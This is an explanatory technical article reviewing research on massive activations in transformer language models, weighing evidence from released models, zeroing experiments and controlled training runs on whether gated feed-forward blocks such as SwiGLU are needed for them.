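# Whether massive activations in transformers depend on gated MLP blocks

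## Transformer blocks, gates and the discovery of massive activations

Massive activations are a handful of extremely large numbers that appear inside trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. As a model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Most of these numbers are small, often below 1, but in most trained language models, a few numbers at a few tokens grow hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest and stay that large through most of the model's layers. These large numbers make it harder to run a model at low numerical precision, and removing them can cause the model to break down.

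Researchers disagree about which part of a transformer causes massive activations. One candidate is the gated feed-forward block, particularly SwiGLU, the version that most open-weight language models now use. Older transformers have a simpler block with no gate.

### The hidden state and the residual sum

A transformer first looks up a vector for each token in a table. This vector is the token's hidden state, also called the residual stream, and each of its coordinates is a channel. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block (or MLP block, for multilayer perceptron). LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta and the standard example in this research, has 32 layers (64 blocks) and 4,096 channels.

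A block does not replace the hidden state. It computes an output from a normalised copy and adds that output to what was there before:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is a token's hidden state before block $i$, and $F_i$ is the computation inside the block. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the hidden state as one long sum, the original token vector plus the outputs of all blocks so far:

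$$h_{i+1} = h_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{Norm}(h_j))$$

If an early block adds 2,000 to a channel, the 2,000 stays there until later blocks add something close to −2,000. A large value that appears in thirty consecutive layers may therefore come from a single block.

The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes scores by comparing the token's query vector with the key vectors of that token and the earlier ones, converts the scores into weights with softmax, and outputs the weighted sum of the corresponding value vectors. Softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to one. Each attention block runs many such computations, called heads, in parallel. The feed-forward block processes each token separately.

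### Normalisation

The formulas above use pre-norm, which normalises only the input to each block. Nothing rescales the running sum, so it can grow. The original 2017 transformer and BERT, Google's 2018 text encoder, instead normalise the sum after each block, which rescales the hidden state. GPT-2 introduced pre-norm to the GPT line, and most language models have kept it.

The older method of normalisation is LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the $d$ channels and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned gain $g_k$ and bias $b_k$ to each channel $k$:

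$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)_k = g_k\,\frac{h_k-\mu}{\sigma} + b_k$$

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed dropping the mean, on the hypothesis that LayerNorm owes its success to the rescaling and not to the centring. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_k = g_k\,\frac{h_k}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}}$$

LayerNorm and RMSNorm perform the same normalisation when the channels average zero. The LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families use RMSNorm, according to *Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026), a study of how weights and activations behave during training. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi-2 use LayerNorm.

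Suppose a vector of 4,096 channels has one entry of 2,000 and all others are 0.2. Its root mean square is about 31, so RMSNorm (before the gain) turns the 2,000 into 64 and each 0.2 into about 0.006. LayerNorm also turns the 2,000 into about 64, and it turns the other entries into about −0.016. The next block therefore receives one entry of about 64 and values near zero elsewhere, so the size of a number in the hidden state is a poor guide to the size of the numbers inside the blocks.

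### Plain and gated feed-forward blocks

A plain MLP block has two weight matrices. The up-projection $W_{\text{up}}$ maps the normalised hidden state to a wider vector, an activation function $\sigma$ acts on each entry of that vector, and the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the result back to the width of the hidden state. (The letter $\sigma$ now stands for the activation function, no longer for a standard deviation, and $h$ for the normalised input.)

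$$F_{\text{plain}}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\cdot\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\cdot h)$$

A gated block has a third matrix, $W_{\text{gate}}$. It computes two projections of the same input, passes one of them through the activation function, and multiplies the two entry by entry, an operation with the symbol $\odot$. With the activation function SiLU this is SwiGLU:

$$F_{\text{gated}}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\cdot\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\cdot h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\cdot h)\big)$$

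The common activation functions ReLU, GELU and SiLU all leave a large positive input practically unchanged and turn a large negative input into zero or nearly zero. ReLU is $\max(0,x)$. GELU is $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. SiLU, also known as Swish, is $x$ times the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$. GELU and SiLU differ from ReLU mainly near zero, where their values are slightly lower. Squared ReLU, which some recent plain blocks use, instead enlarges any input above 1.

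| Input | ReLU | GELU | SiLU | Squared ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | ≈ 0 | −0.0005 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

In a plain block with ReLU, GELU or SiLU, the activation function cannot make a large number larger, so any amplification has to come from the weight matrices. A gated block can also amplify through multiplication. Where the gate is large and positive, the block multiplies two projections of the same input, and the product can grow with the square of that input.

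Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit (GLU), which used a sigmoid activation, for convolutional language models. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) put it into the transformer's feed-forward block and tried several replacements for the sigmoid, including SiLU (SwiGLU) and GELU (GEGLU). Gated blocks have three weight matrices instead of two, so he cut their inner width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count the same. After full pre-training, the model with ungated ReLU blocks reached a log-perplexity of 1.677 on held-out text, compared with 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GEGLU (lower is better). Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain and attributed it to "divine benevolence".

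Developers adopted the gated block anyway. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) names LLaMA, Qwen and Google's PaLM as major families that adopted SwiGLU, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. Gemma and the revised T5 models use GEGLU, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026). The Nemotron-3 architecture still uses the plain block, with squared ReLU where others have SwiGLU, as *Training nGPT* (2026) reports.

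| Feed-forward block | Activation function | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | ReLU | original transformer, OPT |
| Plain | GELU | BERT, GPT-2, MPT, Falcon-7B and 40B, Phi-2 |
| Plain | squared ReLU | Nemotron-3 |
| Gated (SwiGLU) | SiLU | PaLM, LLaMA, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen, DeepSeek-V2, Kimi K2 |
| Gated (GEGLU) | GELU | T5-v1.1, Gemma |

GPT-2 uses a plain MLP block with LayerNorm, while LLaMA uses a gated block with RMSNorm, and the models also differ in size and training data. A difference in massive activations between two model families is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the gate alone.

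### From outlier dimensions to massive activations

Researchers noticed unusually large values in transformers before gated blocks became standard. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for channels in BERT-type models whose LayerNorm gain and bias were both far from the average in many layers. Two of BERT-base's 768 channels, numbers 308 and 381, met this criterion. Setting their gain and bias to zero in all 12 layers, a change to 48 parameters, raised the model's loss at filling in masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to randomly chosen pairs of ordinary channels gave a loss of 2.31. The researchers saw a similar effect in GPT-2, and in a brief check on BERT they found abnormally large values in the outlier channels for up to 95% of tokens.

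Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, encountered large values while trying to store a model's numbers as 8-bit integers, a form of compression called quantisation. The simplest scheme scales all values so that the largest becomes 127, then rounds the rest. If one value is 100 times larger than the others, the others all round to −1, 0 or 1 and lose most of their information. They found "outlier features", channels with values up to 20 times larger than elsewhere, which spread as models grew. At about 6.7 billion parameters, these features appeared in every layer and affected 75% of the positions in a sequence. One sequence contained about 150,000 outlier values, all in six channels. Setting those channels to zero raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 600 to 1,000 percent, while zeroing the same number of random channels raised it by about 0.1 percent.

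In both cases, the large values occur in a single channel across most tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Mingjie Sun et al., 2024) reported large values that are much rarer. Sun et al. fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and examined the hidden state in a middle layer, which contains about 40,000 numbers for a sentence of about ten tokens. At most four of these were massive. In one such hidden state, the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2.

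The positions of the massive activations were nearly fixed. In LLaMA2-7B they always occurred in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In the 13-billion-parameter version they occurred only at the first token, in two other channels. Later work calls these tokens and channels spike tokens and spike channels. The activations also appeared abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B they were absent after layer 1, present after layer 2, and nearly constant until layer 30.

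Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) checked whether massive activations were the same as the outlier features already known. They applied the definition of Dettmers and colleagues to the two LLaMA2 models and found 10 and 25 outlier features, none of which shared a channel with a massive activation. The outlier dimensions of BERT therefore show that a model with ungated MLP blocks can develop extreme channels, but not that it develops massive activations.

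Removing the massive activations did as much damage as removing the earlier outliers. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, at the layer where they first appear, reduced average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Replacing them with their average values over 100 texts left accuracy at 68.94%, so the model's performance depends on these activations being large but hardly on whether they vary with the text.

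### Attention sinks

Massive activations tend to occur at tokens that also receive a lot of attention. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term attention sink for a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. A common explanation is that softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant, and a token that carries little meaning is a harmless place for it. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey more than 200 studies and report attention sinks in BERT and vision transformers as well as in language models that generate text.

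Xiao and colleagues tested the idea by training two 160-million-parameter models, one with an extra learnable token at the start of every training text. On long streams of text, the model with the extra token performed well when it kept only that token as its sink, while the ordinary model had to keep several initial tokens to remain stable.

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) found that from layer 3 onward attention concentrates on exactly the tokens that carry them. This does not establish that either one causes the other, and later experiments suppressed massive activations while attention sinks remained.

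### The disputed role of the gate

Two studies connect the large values with the gated block. Yang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, found extreme values at the input of the down-projection inside gated blocks. In models without gates, the values at that point were modest, but the hidden states of both kinds of model contained very large values. Shangwen Sun et al. (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations in the hidden state to one or two early feed-forward blocks and described how SwiGLU can produce them. They worked mainly with Llama and Qwen models, which all use SwiGLU. Their tracing can show that the feed-forward block, rather than the attention block, is responsible, but it cannot show what a block without a gate would have done in the same place.

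Shvetsov and colleagues observed spikes in a small GPT model with ungated blocks and concluded that spiking is a general property of transformer language models. However, they measured the input of the down-projection rather than the hidden state, so they may have observed a different kind of spike. Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) provide more direct evidence, having found massive activations in GPT-2, MPT, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, none of which has a gate. The hidden state can therefore reach very large values without a gate. It remains open whether ungated blocks produce these values by the same mechanism as gated ones, and whether adding a gate to an otherwise unchanged model makes them larger or more frequent.

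## What counts as a spike and where it is measured

Researchers who disagree about the role of gates have often measured different things. Some examined the hidden state, while others examined a vector inside the feed-forward block. They also differed in whether they recorded the size of the largest value or how far it stood out from the rest. These choices can change the answer for the same model.

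### The 2024 threshold

The usual definition comes from Mingjie Sun et al. (2024). They count an entry $a$ of the hidden state $h$ as massive if it meets two conditions:

$$|a| > 100 \quad\text{and}\quad |a| \ge 1000\cdot\mathrm{median}(|h|)$$

The median covers all channels of all tokens at that layer. Mingjie Sun et al. called the definition loose and wrote "at least or around" 1,000 times the median. In their LLaMA2-7B example, the fifth-largest entry was 157, which is above 100 but only about 785 times the median of 0.2, so the number of massive activations depends on how strictly one reads the rule. LLaMA2-13B is clearer: its two largest entries were 1,264 and 781, and no other entry was above 51.

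The threshold works poorly for small models. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of nine language models with plain MLP blocks and between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. In the smallest model, a few entries at layer 3 are far larger than all the others in the model, but they stay well below 100 and reach only 83 times the median. The ratio is 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the largest. Because the pattern looked the same at every size, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues dropped the threshold and tracked the largest entry relative to the median.

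Comparing a small ungated model with a large gated one could therefore show massive activations only in the gated model, even if the gate had no effect.

### Largest entry, ratio and root mean square

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, distinguish three measures of size. They apply them to the hidden state $x$ of a single token, the attention sink, with $d$ channels:

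$$\text{largest entry}=\max_k |x_k|$$

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\max_k |x_k|}{\mathrm{median}_k |x_k|}$$

$$\mathrm{rms}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2}$$

The three need not move together. The ratio can rise while the largest entry falls, because the median may fall faster. Here is an invented token with five channels at two points in training:

| | Channels | Largest entry | Median | Ratio | Root mean square |
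|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 400, 2, 1, 1, 0.5 | 400 | 1 | 400 | 179 |
| Later | 300, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.1 | 300 | 0.25 | 1,200 | 134 |

The largest entry and the root mean square both fall by a quarter, while the ratio triples. Under the 2024 threshold, this token gains a massive activation even though its largest entry shrinks. McClendon and colleagues saw the same divergence in real training runs.

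The root mean square matters because normalisation divides by it (or, in LayerNorm, by the closely related standard deviation). But it describes the whole token, so it does not show how many channels are large. McClendon and colleagues trained a 51-million-parameter model in which removing the largest channel changed the token's root mean square by only about 5%, since other channels were nearly as large. They therefore also report "isolation", the largest ratio between neighbouring entries when the token's entries are sorted by size. A value near 1 means the sizes form a continuum, and a high value means a few channels are much larger than the rest. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, isolation rose from near 1 to about 17 over training. The figures for LLaMA2-13B imply a value of at least 15, since the sizes drop from 781 to 51.

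The choice of measure can also change whether a remedy appears to work. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model with changes meant to suppress massive activations. One change gave each attention head an extra learnable key and value. Another rescaled the weights during training to control their variance.

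| Version | Largest entry | Median | Ratio (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1,416 | 0.8 | 1,770 |
| Extra key and value | 1,512 | 3.1 | 488 |
| Rescaled weights | 235 | 0.2 | 1,175 |

The extra key and value slightly increased the largest entry, whereas rescaling greatly reduced it. But the extra key and value lowered the ratio more than rescaling did. Owen and colleagues still listed this method as a failure, although its ratio of 488 is below the cut-off of 1,000 that they had adopted from Mingjie Sun et al. (2024).

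### Spikes inside the feed-forward block

All of these measures describe the hidden state. Yang, Kim and Kim looked elsewhere, at the vector just before the down-projection. Call this vector $z$. In a gated block it is the result of the entry-by-entry multiplication. An extreme entry of $z$ is a down-projection input spike. It exists only inside the block, and the next layer never receives it directly. For a normalised input $h$, the block adds to channel $k$ of the hidden state a weighted sum over all entries of $z$:

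$$F(h)_k = \sum_j (W_{\text{down}})_{kj}\, z_j$$

A spike in an entry of $z$ and a spike in the channel can in principle each occur without the other. If 100 entries of $z$ equal 20 and each has a weight of 0.5, the block adds 1,000 to the channel. A single entry of 1,000 with a weight of 0.01 adds only 10.

To find out which parts of a model are hard to store in 8 bits, Yang and colleagues ran 512 random samples of web text from the C4 dataset through each model and recorded the largest magnitude in the hidden state after every layer. They also recorded the largest magnitude in the inputs to four groups of weight matrices: the query, key and value projections, the attention output projection, the up-projection together with the gate, and the down-projection.

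Yang and colleagues studied gated models (LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Mixtral, Mistral, SOLAR, StableLM-2 and Gemma) and ungated ones (OPT, MPT, Pythia, Falcon and Phi-2). In the gated models, the down-projection received very large inputs in a few early and late layers. The large hidden states began around the early spikes and lasted until the late ones. Yang and colleagues concluded from this that the feed-forward block helps enlarge the hidden state through the residual sum. In Mixtral, which has eight parallel feed-forward blocks per layer, the spike appeared in one of the eight.

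The spikes also occurred at very few tokens, such as the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS, a marker that many models expect before the text), a line break or an apostrophe. The values were extreme only at the first occurrence of such a token and modest at later ones. Yang and colleagues noted that Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) had found massive activations at the same kinds of token.

To test whether the spikes cause the damage from 8-bit storage, Yang and colleagues ranked the inputs by how far the most extreme token exceeded the median token. In Mistral-7B, rounding only the four top-ranked inputs raised perplexity from 8.35 to 69.45, while rounding four from the middle of the ranking left it at 8.35. Converting all of LLaMA-2-13B to 8 bits raised its perplexity on a standard text from 4.79 to 34.09, and leaving the 6 worst of the 160 inputs unrounded brought it back to 5.24. Adding a short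 prefix before the text instead, so that the spikes occurred there and the model could process them in advance at full precision, lowered it to 6.00.

Yang and colleagues found no spikes at the down-projection input in the ungated models and concluded that the gated block systematically generates them. The comparison supports an association but does not isolate the gate, since only StableLM-2 combines a gate with LayerNorm and no model combines an ungated block with RMSNorm. Yang and colleagues also set no numerical cut-off for a spike, so their finding of no spikes means that the ungated models' maxima looked modest beside those of the gated models.

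### Why modest inputs do not rule out massive activations

The ungated models still had large hidden states. An ungated block can write a large value by summing many moderate entries, or several blocks can each add part of it. Both are compatible with the absence of spikes in the down-projection input.

The large hidden states do not by themselves prove that a model has massive activations either. A maximum over 512 samples shows that some entry was large, but not whether it was large at one token or at nearly all of them, which requires knowing the positions. Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) examined the positions and found that the large values in several ungated models occur at a few particular tokens, as the definition requires.

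*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes activation outliers, weight outliers and attention outliers. It divides activation outliers by location into those in a layer's output (massive activations) and those in the input to the down-projection. Weight outliers are extreme entries in the weight matrices, mostly in the down-projection, and attention outliers are attention sinks.

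An and colleagues used a cut-off of 1,000 times the mean for activations, whereas Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) used the median. The rule based on the mean is stricter because a massive activation raises the mean but hardly affects the median. In a vector with one entry of 2,000 and 4,095 entries of 0.2, the large entry is 10,000 times the median but only about 2,900 times the mean. When applied to attention, the same cut-off cannot identify a sink in a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens. Each token's attention weights add up to one, so the average token receives a total of one, and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the text. Su and colleagues nevertheless give this rule in their survey as a practical criterion for sinks.

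In LLaMA2-7B, a gated model, An and colleagues found down-projection input spikes only in a few early and late layers, while massive activations persisted through the middle layers. The spikes and massive activations occurred at the same tokens in 100% of cases, and massive activations coincided with attention outliers in 95%. Examining either the hidden state or the down-projection input therefore identifies the same spike tokens in such a model, but the ungated models of Yang and colleagues show that the two measurements are not equivalent.

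The studies differ both in where they measured and in what they counted:

| Study | Location | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) | hidden state | above 100 and about 1,000 times the median |
| Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues | hidden state | ratio of largest entry to median, no cut-off |
| McClendon and colleagues | hidden state of the sink token | largest channel, with its isolation |
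| Yang and colleagues | hidden state and block inputs, separately | largest magnitude, no cut-off |
| An and colleagues | hidden state and down-projection input, separately | 1,000 times the mean |
| Shvetsov and colleagues | down-projection input | largest and smallest value |

### Outlier dimensions and loss spikes

Two other phenomena have similar names. The first is the last-layer outlier dimension, which Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They ran 50,000 text fragments through eight models and ranked all last-layer values by magnitude. A channel counts as an outlier dimension if its median value falls in the top 1%, so it is extreme for at least half of the inputs. The models had between 4 and 38 such channels.

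Outlier dimensions are large across most inputs, whereas massive activations occur only at particular tokens and mainly in the middle layers. The two also differ in function. Macocco and colleagues concluded that outlier dimensions generally push a model towards frequent words. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, setting all 36 outlier dimensions to zero reduced next-word prediction accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. When only these 36 dimensions were kept, the model predicted 195 different tokens, mostly common ones such as "the", compared with 7,504 for the intact model. Macocco and colleagues also applied the criterion of An and colleagues to the last layer and found no massive activations. Large last-layer values in a plain-MLP model are therefore not evidence that massive activations can form without a gate.

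A spike in the training loss is a sudden jump in a model's prediction error during training, and it is not tied to a particular token or channel. Massive activations, by contrast, remain in the finished model, and in Pythia they develop along smooth curves.

### Gradual growth, small models and the first token

Owen and colleagues, summarising earlier work, note that massive activations appear within one layer in LLaMA2-7B but build up over many layers in Phi-2 and OPT. The 2024 threshold covers gradual build-up too, because it applies to the size of an entry, however many layers contributed to it. If twenty layers each add 10 to the same channel, the result is 200, which is a massive activation where the median is 0.2 or less. A search for one block with an enormous output, or for a spike in the down-projection input, would find nothing in this case. Researchers who require a sudden jump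 in their definition would therefore exclude some ungated models from the start.

GPT-nano, the small ungated model of Shvetsov and colleagues, is harder to classify. The inputs to its down-projection range from near 0 to a maximum of about 39 to 42, whereas the inputs to its up-projection lie between about −7 and 7. Shvetsov and colleagues counted the one-sided down-projection inputs as spikes and argued that a gate is not required. The minimum near 0 is weak evidence of spikes, because ReLU and similar functions remove negative values in every plain block. The maximum is below 100, but this does not rule out a spike, because that threshold applies to the hidden state and fails for small models anyway. The range also does not show how far the largest entry exceeds a typical one.

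The GPT-nano result therefore need not contradict Yang and colleagues. They compared down-projection inputs in much larger ungated models with those in gated models, and a value of 40 could be modest by that comparison but extreme within a small model. The result shows that a plain block can produce fairly large down-projection inputs, but not that GPT-nano's hidden state contains massive activations.

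The choice of input can make massive activations disappear. Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) left out the BOS token by default. When they added it, the massive activations of the two smaller LLaMA2 models stayed in the same positions, while some of those in Mixtral moved to the new token. Owen and colleagues tested more models with and without the token. Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had massive activations only when the text began with it, and in three Gemma-3 models the values were much smaller without it. All of these models have gated blocks, so a researcher who tests without the BOS token could wrongly conclude that some gated models have no massive activations.

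Leaving the first position out of the measurement has a similar effect. In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the starting token, so an average or maximum over the remaining tokens would miss them all. McClendon and colleagues avoid this problem by finding the token with the largest activations in each model, since it is not always the first.

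## Models with and without gates compared

One model with a plain MLP block that clearly has massive activations would be enough to show that they don't require a gate, even if that model differs from gated models in many other ways. Testing whether a gate makes massive activations larger or more common is harder, because it requires models that differ only in the gate.

### Released models

Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) had already supplied four such counterexamples in GPT-2, MPT, Falcon-40B and Phi-2. The positions of the massive activations do not separate these ungated models from gated ones either. In GPT-2, MPT and the gated LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occur only at the starting token. In Falcon-40B, Phi-2 and the gated models LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral, they also occur at punctuation marks and at words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of".

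Owen and colleagues applied the 2024 threshold to eighteen released models, with the BOS token at the start of the text. All five models with plain blocks (GPT-2, OPT-6.7B, Phi-2, Falcon-7B and Falcon-2-11B) had massive activations, as did twelve of the thirteen gated models. The exception was OLMo-2-7B, although the earlier OLMo-7B, also gated, had them. Gates are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for massive activations.

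The survey also found some massive activations outside the usual token positions, at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold", in both the ungated Falcon-7B and two gated Gemma-3 models.

### Setting massive activations to zero

Massive activations could exist in models with and without gates but matter in only one kind. Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) tested their importance in two LLaMA2 models, both gated, by setting the values to zero only at the layer where they first appear. Owen and colleagues repeated this test on all the models in their survey that had massive activations.

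They also repeated the replacement using averages, one for the first token and another for all later tokens, because values at the first token are on a very different scale.

The table shows the effect of zeroing on perplexity for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Block | Unmodified | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | plain | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | plain | 64.40 | 64.30 |
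| GPT-2 | plain | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| Falcon-2-11B | plain | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Falcon-7B | plain | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-3-12B | gated | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4 | gated | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-1B | gated | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | gated | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Gemma-2-2B | gated | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B | gated | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | gated | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | gated | 5.13 | 8,977 |
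| OLMo-7B | gated | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | gated | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Mistral-7B | gated | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Gemma-7B | gated | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

A model that guessed uniformly among LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B had far higher perplexities after their massive activations were set to zero, so they gave the correct tokens almost no probability. Replacing the massive activations with their averages changed WikiText perplexity by at most 0.02 in any model, so models work almost as well with a constant in place of the real value, whether or not they have gates.

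Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity at least tenfold in eight of the twelve gated models but in only one of the five plain ones. In the remaining eight models it rose by 11% or less. This suggests that gated models depend more on them, but the sample is small. If gating had no effect on the damage, a split at least this favourable to the plain models would still occur by chance about one time in nine. The gated models are also not independent, since six are Gemma models and three are LLaMA models.

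The test may also be weaker for models that build up their massive activations over many layers. In LLaMA-2-7B, the massive activations reach nearly their full size in one layer, so zeroing them there removes them permanently. In a model with gradual buildup, the first entry to cross the threshold is still far below its final size. Zeroing it removes only what has accumulated by then, and later blocks can keep adding to the same channel. OPT and Phi-2 build up their massive activations gradually, and zeroing hardly affected either model. They may not need their massive activations, or later blocks may have replaced what the test removed. Zeroing the same channels after every layer would distinguish the two explanations.

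Owen and colleagues saw a weak link between the damage and how a model's largest values change across its layers. Damage tended to be severe in models whose largest values rise quickly in the first layers, stay level and fall quickly at the end, as in LLaMA-2-7B. It was moderate in Falcon-7B, where the rise is slightly more gradual, and small in Falcon-2-11B, where the values climb in several steps through the middle layers. Gemma-7B did not fit the pattern, because its largest values occur in the last layer, yet it had the worst damage of all. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which massive activations a model needs.

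Phi-2's result deserves particular caution. Its perplexity before any change was 64.40, twice that of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. Something else in the test may already have been impairing Phi-2.

### Differences other than the gate

As with GPT-2 and LLaMA, the plain and gated models in this survey differ in normalisation, age and training data as well as in the gate.

Differences within a single model family show how much these other factors can matter. All three Gemma-3 models in the survey are gated, but zeroing raised perplexity by 0.5% in the 12-billion-parameter model, by 4% in the smallest and 25-fold in the middle-sized one. The two Gemma-2 models differed almost as much. Among the models without gates, Falcon-7B's perplexity rose tenfold and Falcon-2-11B's rose by 8%. Zeroing barely changed perplexity in either Microsoft's Phi-2, which is ungated, or Phi-4, which is gated.

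The sizes of massive activations are also hard to compare between gated and ungated models. Some of the largest known ones occur in gated models. Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) found values above 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B, and those in Gemma-3 exceed 65,536, the upper limit of a common 16-bit number format. However, Gemma-3 also normalises the output of each block, which most models do not, and LLaMA2-70B is much larger than any of the ungated models in either survey.

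Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) trained three versions of GPT-2, which has no gated MLP blocks. Massive activations disappeared in the version that gave each attention head an extra learnable key and value, but remained in the ordinary version and in one with an extra sink token at the start. Owen and colleagues confirmed that the extra key and value greatly reduced the largest values in GPT-2, but the same change did not reduce them in their gated LLaMA model.

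The contrast could mean that gated blocks have an additional cause of massive activations. But the GPT-2 model in the experiment had 124 million parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens of text, while the LLaMA model had about a billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens from a broader mixture. The two also use different normalisation, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the gate.

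### A controlled comparison

Shangwen Sun et al. (2026) removed most of these differences by training their own models from scratch. Their baseline follows LLaMA2-7B's design, including RMSNorm and SwiGLU blocks with an inner width of 11,008. They trained it on DCLM, a public dataset of filtered web text, with a stated budget of 100 billion tokens.

They then replaced the feed-forward block in every layer and kept the rest of the setup fixed. One version used a plain MLP block with GELU. Another used a single linear layer, meaning one weight matrix and no activation function. The last used additional attention blocks instead.

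For each version, Shangwen Sun et al. measured the largest activation on randomly sampled web text. They also measured the sink ratio, the share of attention heads with a strong attention sink. A head counts if it gives, on average, more than 30% of its attention to one position in the first half of a 64-token text.

| Feed-forward design | Largest activation | Perplexity | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
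| SwiGLU | 3,818 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| Plain MLP with GELU | 3,369 | 10.1 | 69.3% |
| Single linear layer | 688 | 12.5 | 58.9% |
| Attention only | 637 | 10.8 | 73.9% |

The plain GELU version reached almost the same maximum activation as the SwiGLU version at the same perplexity, so the choice between them makes little difference to the size of massive activations in this setup. The plain version also uses RMSNorm, a pairing missing from the released models that Yang, Kim and Kim had compared, so RMSNorm cannot be what prevents massive activations in plain models. Attention sinks also formed without the gate, and were more common in the plain version than in the SwiGLU version.

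The remaining gap of 12% is too small to attribute to the gate. Shangwen Sun et al. also varied the training settings of the SwiGLU baseline without changing its architecture, and the largest activation changed by much more than that. It fell to 1,447 with a quarter of the learning rate and rose to 12,275 without weight decay, which keeps weights small. Training on twice as many tokens roughly halved it, to 1,848. Other training settings could easily reverse the order of SwiGLU and GELU.

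The drop to below 700 in the other two designs is harder to dismiss, because it lies outside the range that the training settings produced. Poorer training does not explain it. The attention-only model had a perplexity of 10.8 and a largest activation of 637, while a SwiGLU model trained with half the usual learning rate had a nearly identical perplexity, 10.7, but a largest activation of 2,251. A feed-forward block with an activation function, gated or not, thus appears to make the largest values several times larger. According to Shangwen Sun et al., this is because SwiGLU and GELU blocks can produce these values in a single step, while linear and attention blocks have to accumulate them over many layers.

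Shangwen Sun et al. also count the values of 688 and 637 as massive activations, and conclude that the block design is "not a prerequisite". This part of the conclusion is less secure, because both values exceed 100 but, without the median, it is unclear whether they also reach 1,000 times the typical entry. In another experiment, they added a second normalisation step to each block, which gave a largest activation of 520, and they described this as a suppression of massive activations. The difference between 520 and 637 is too small to separate models that have massive activations from models that do not. The GELU result avoids this problem because 3,369 is close to the baseline.

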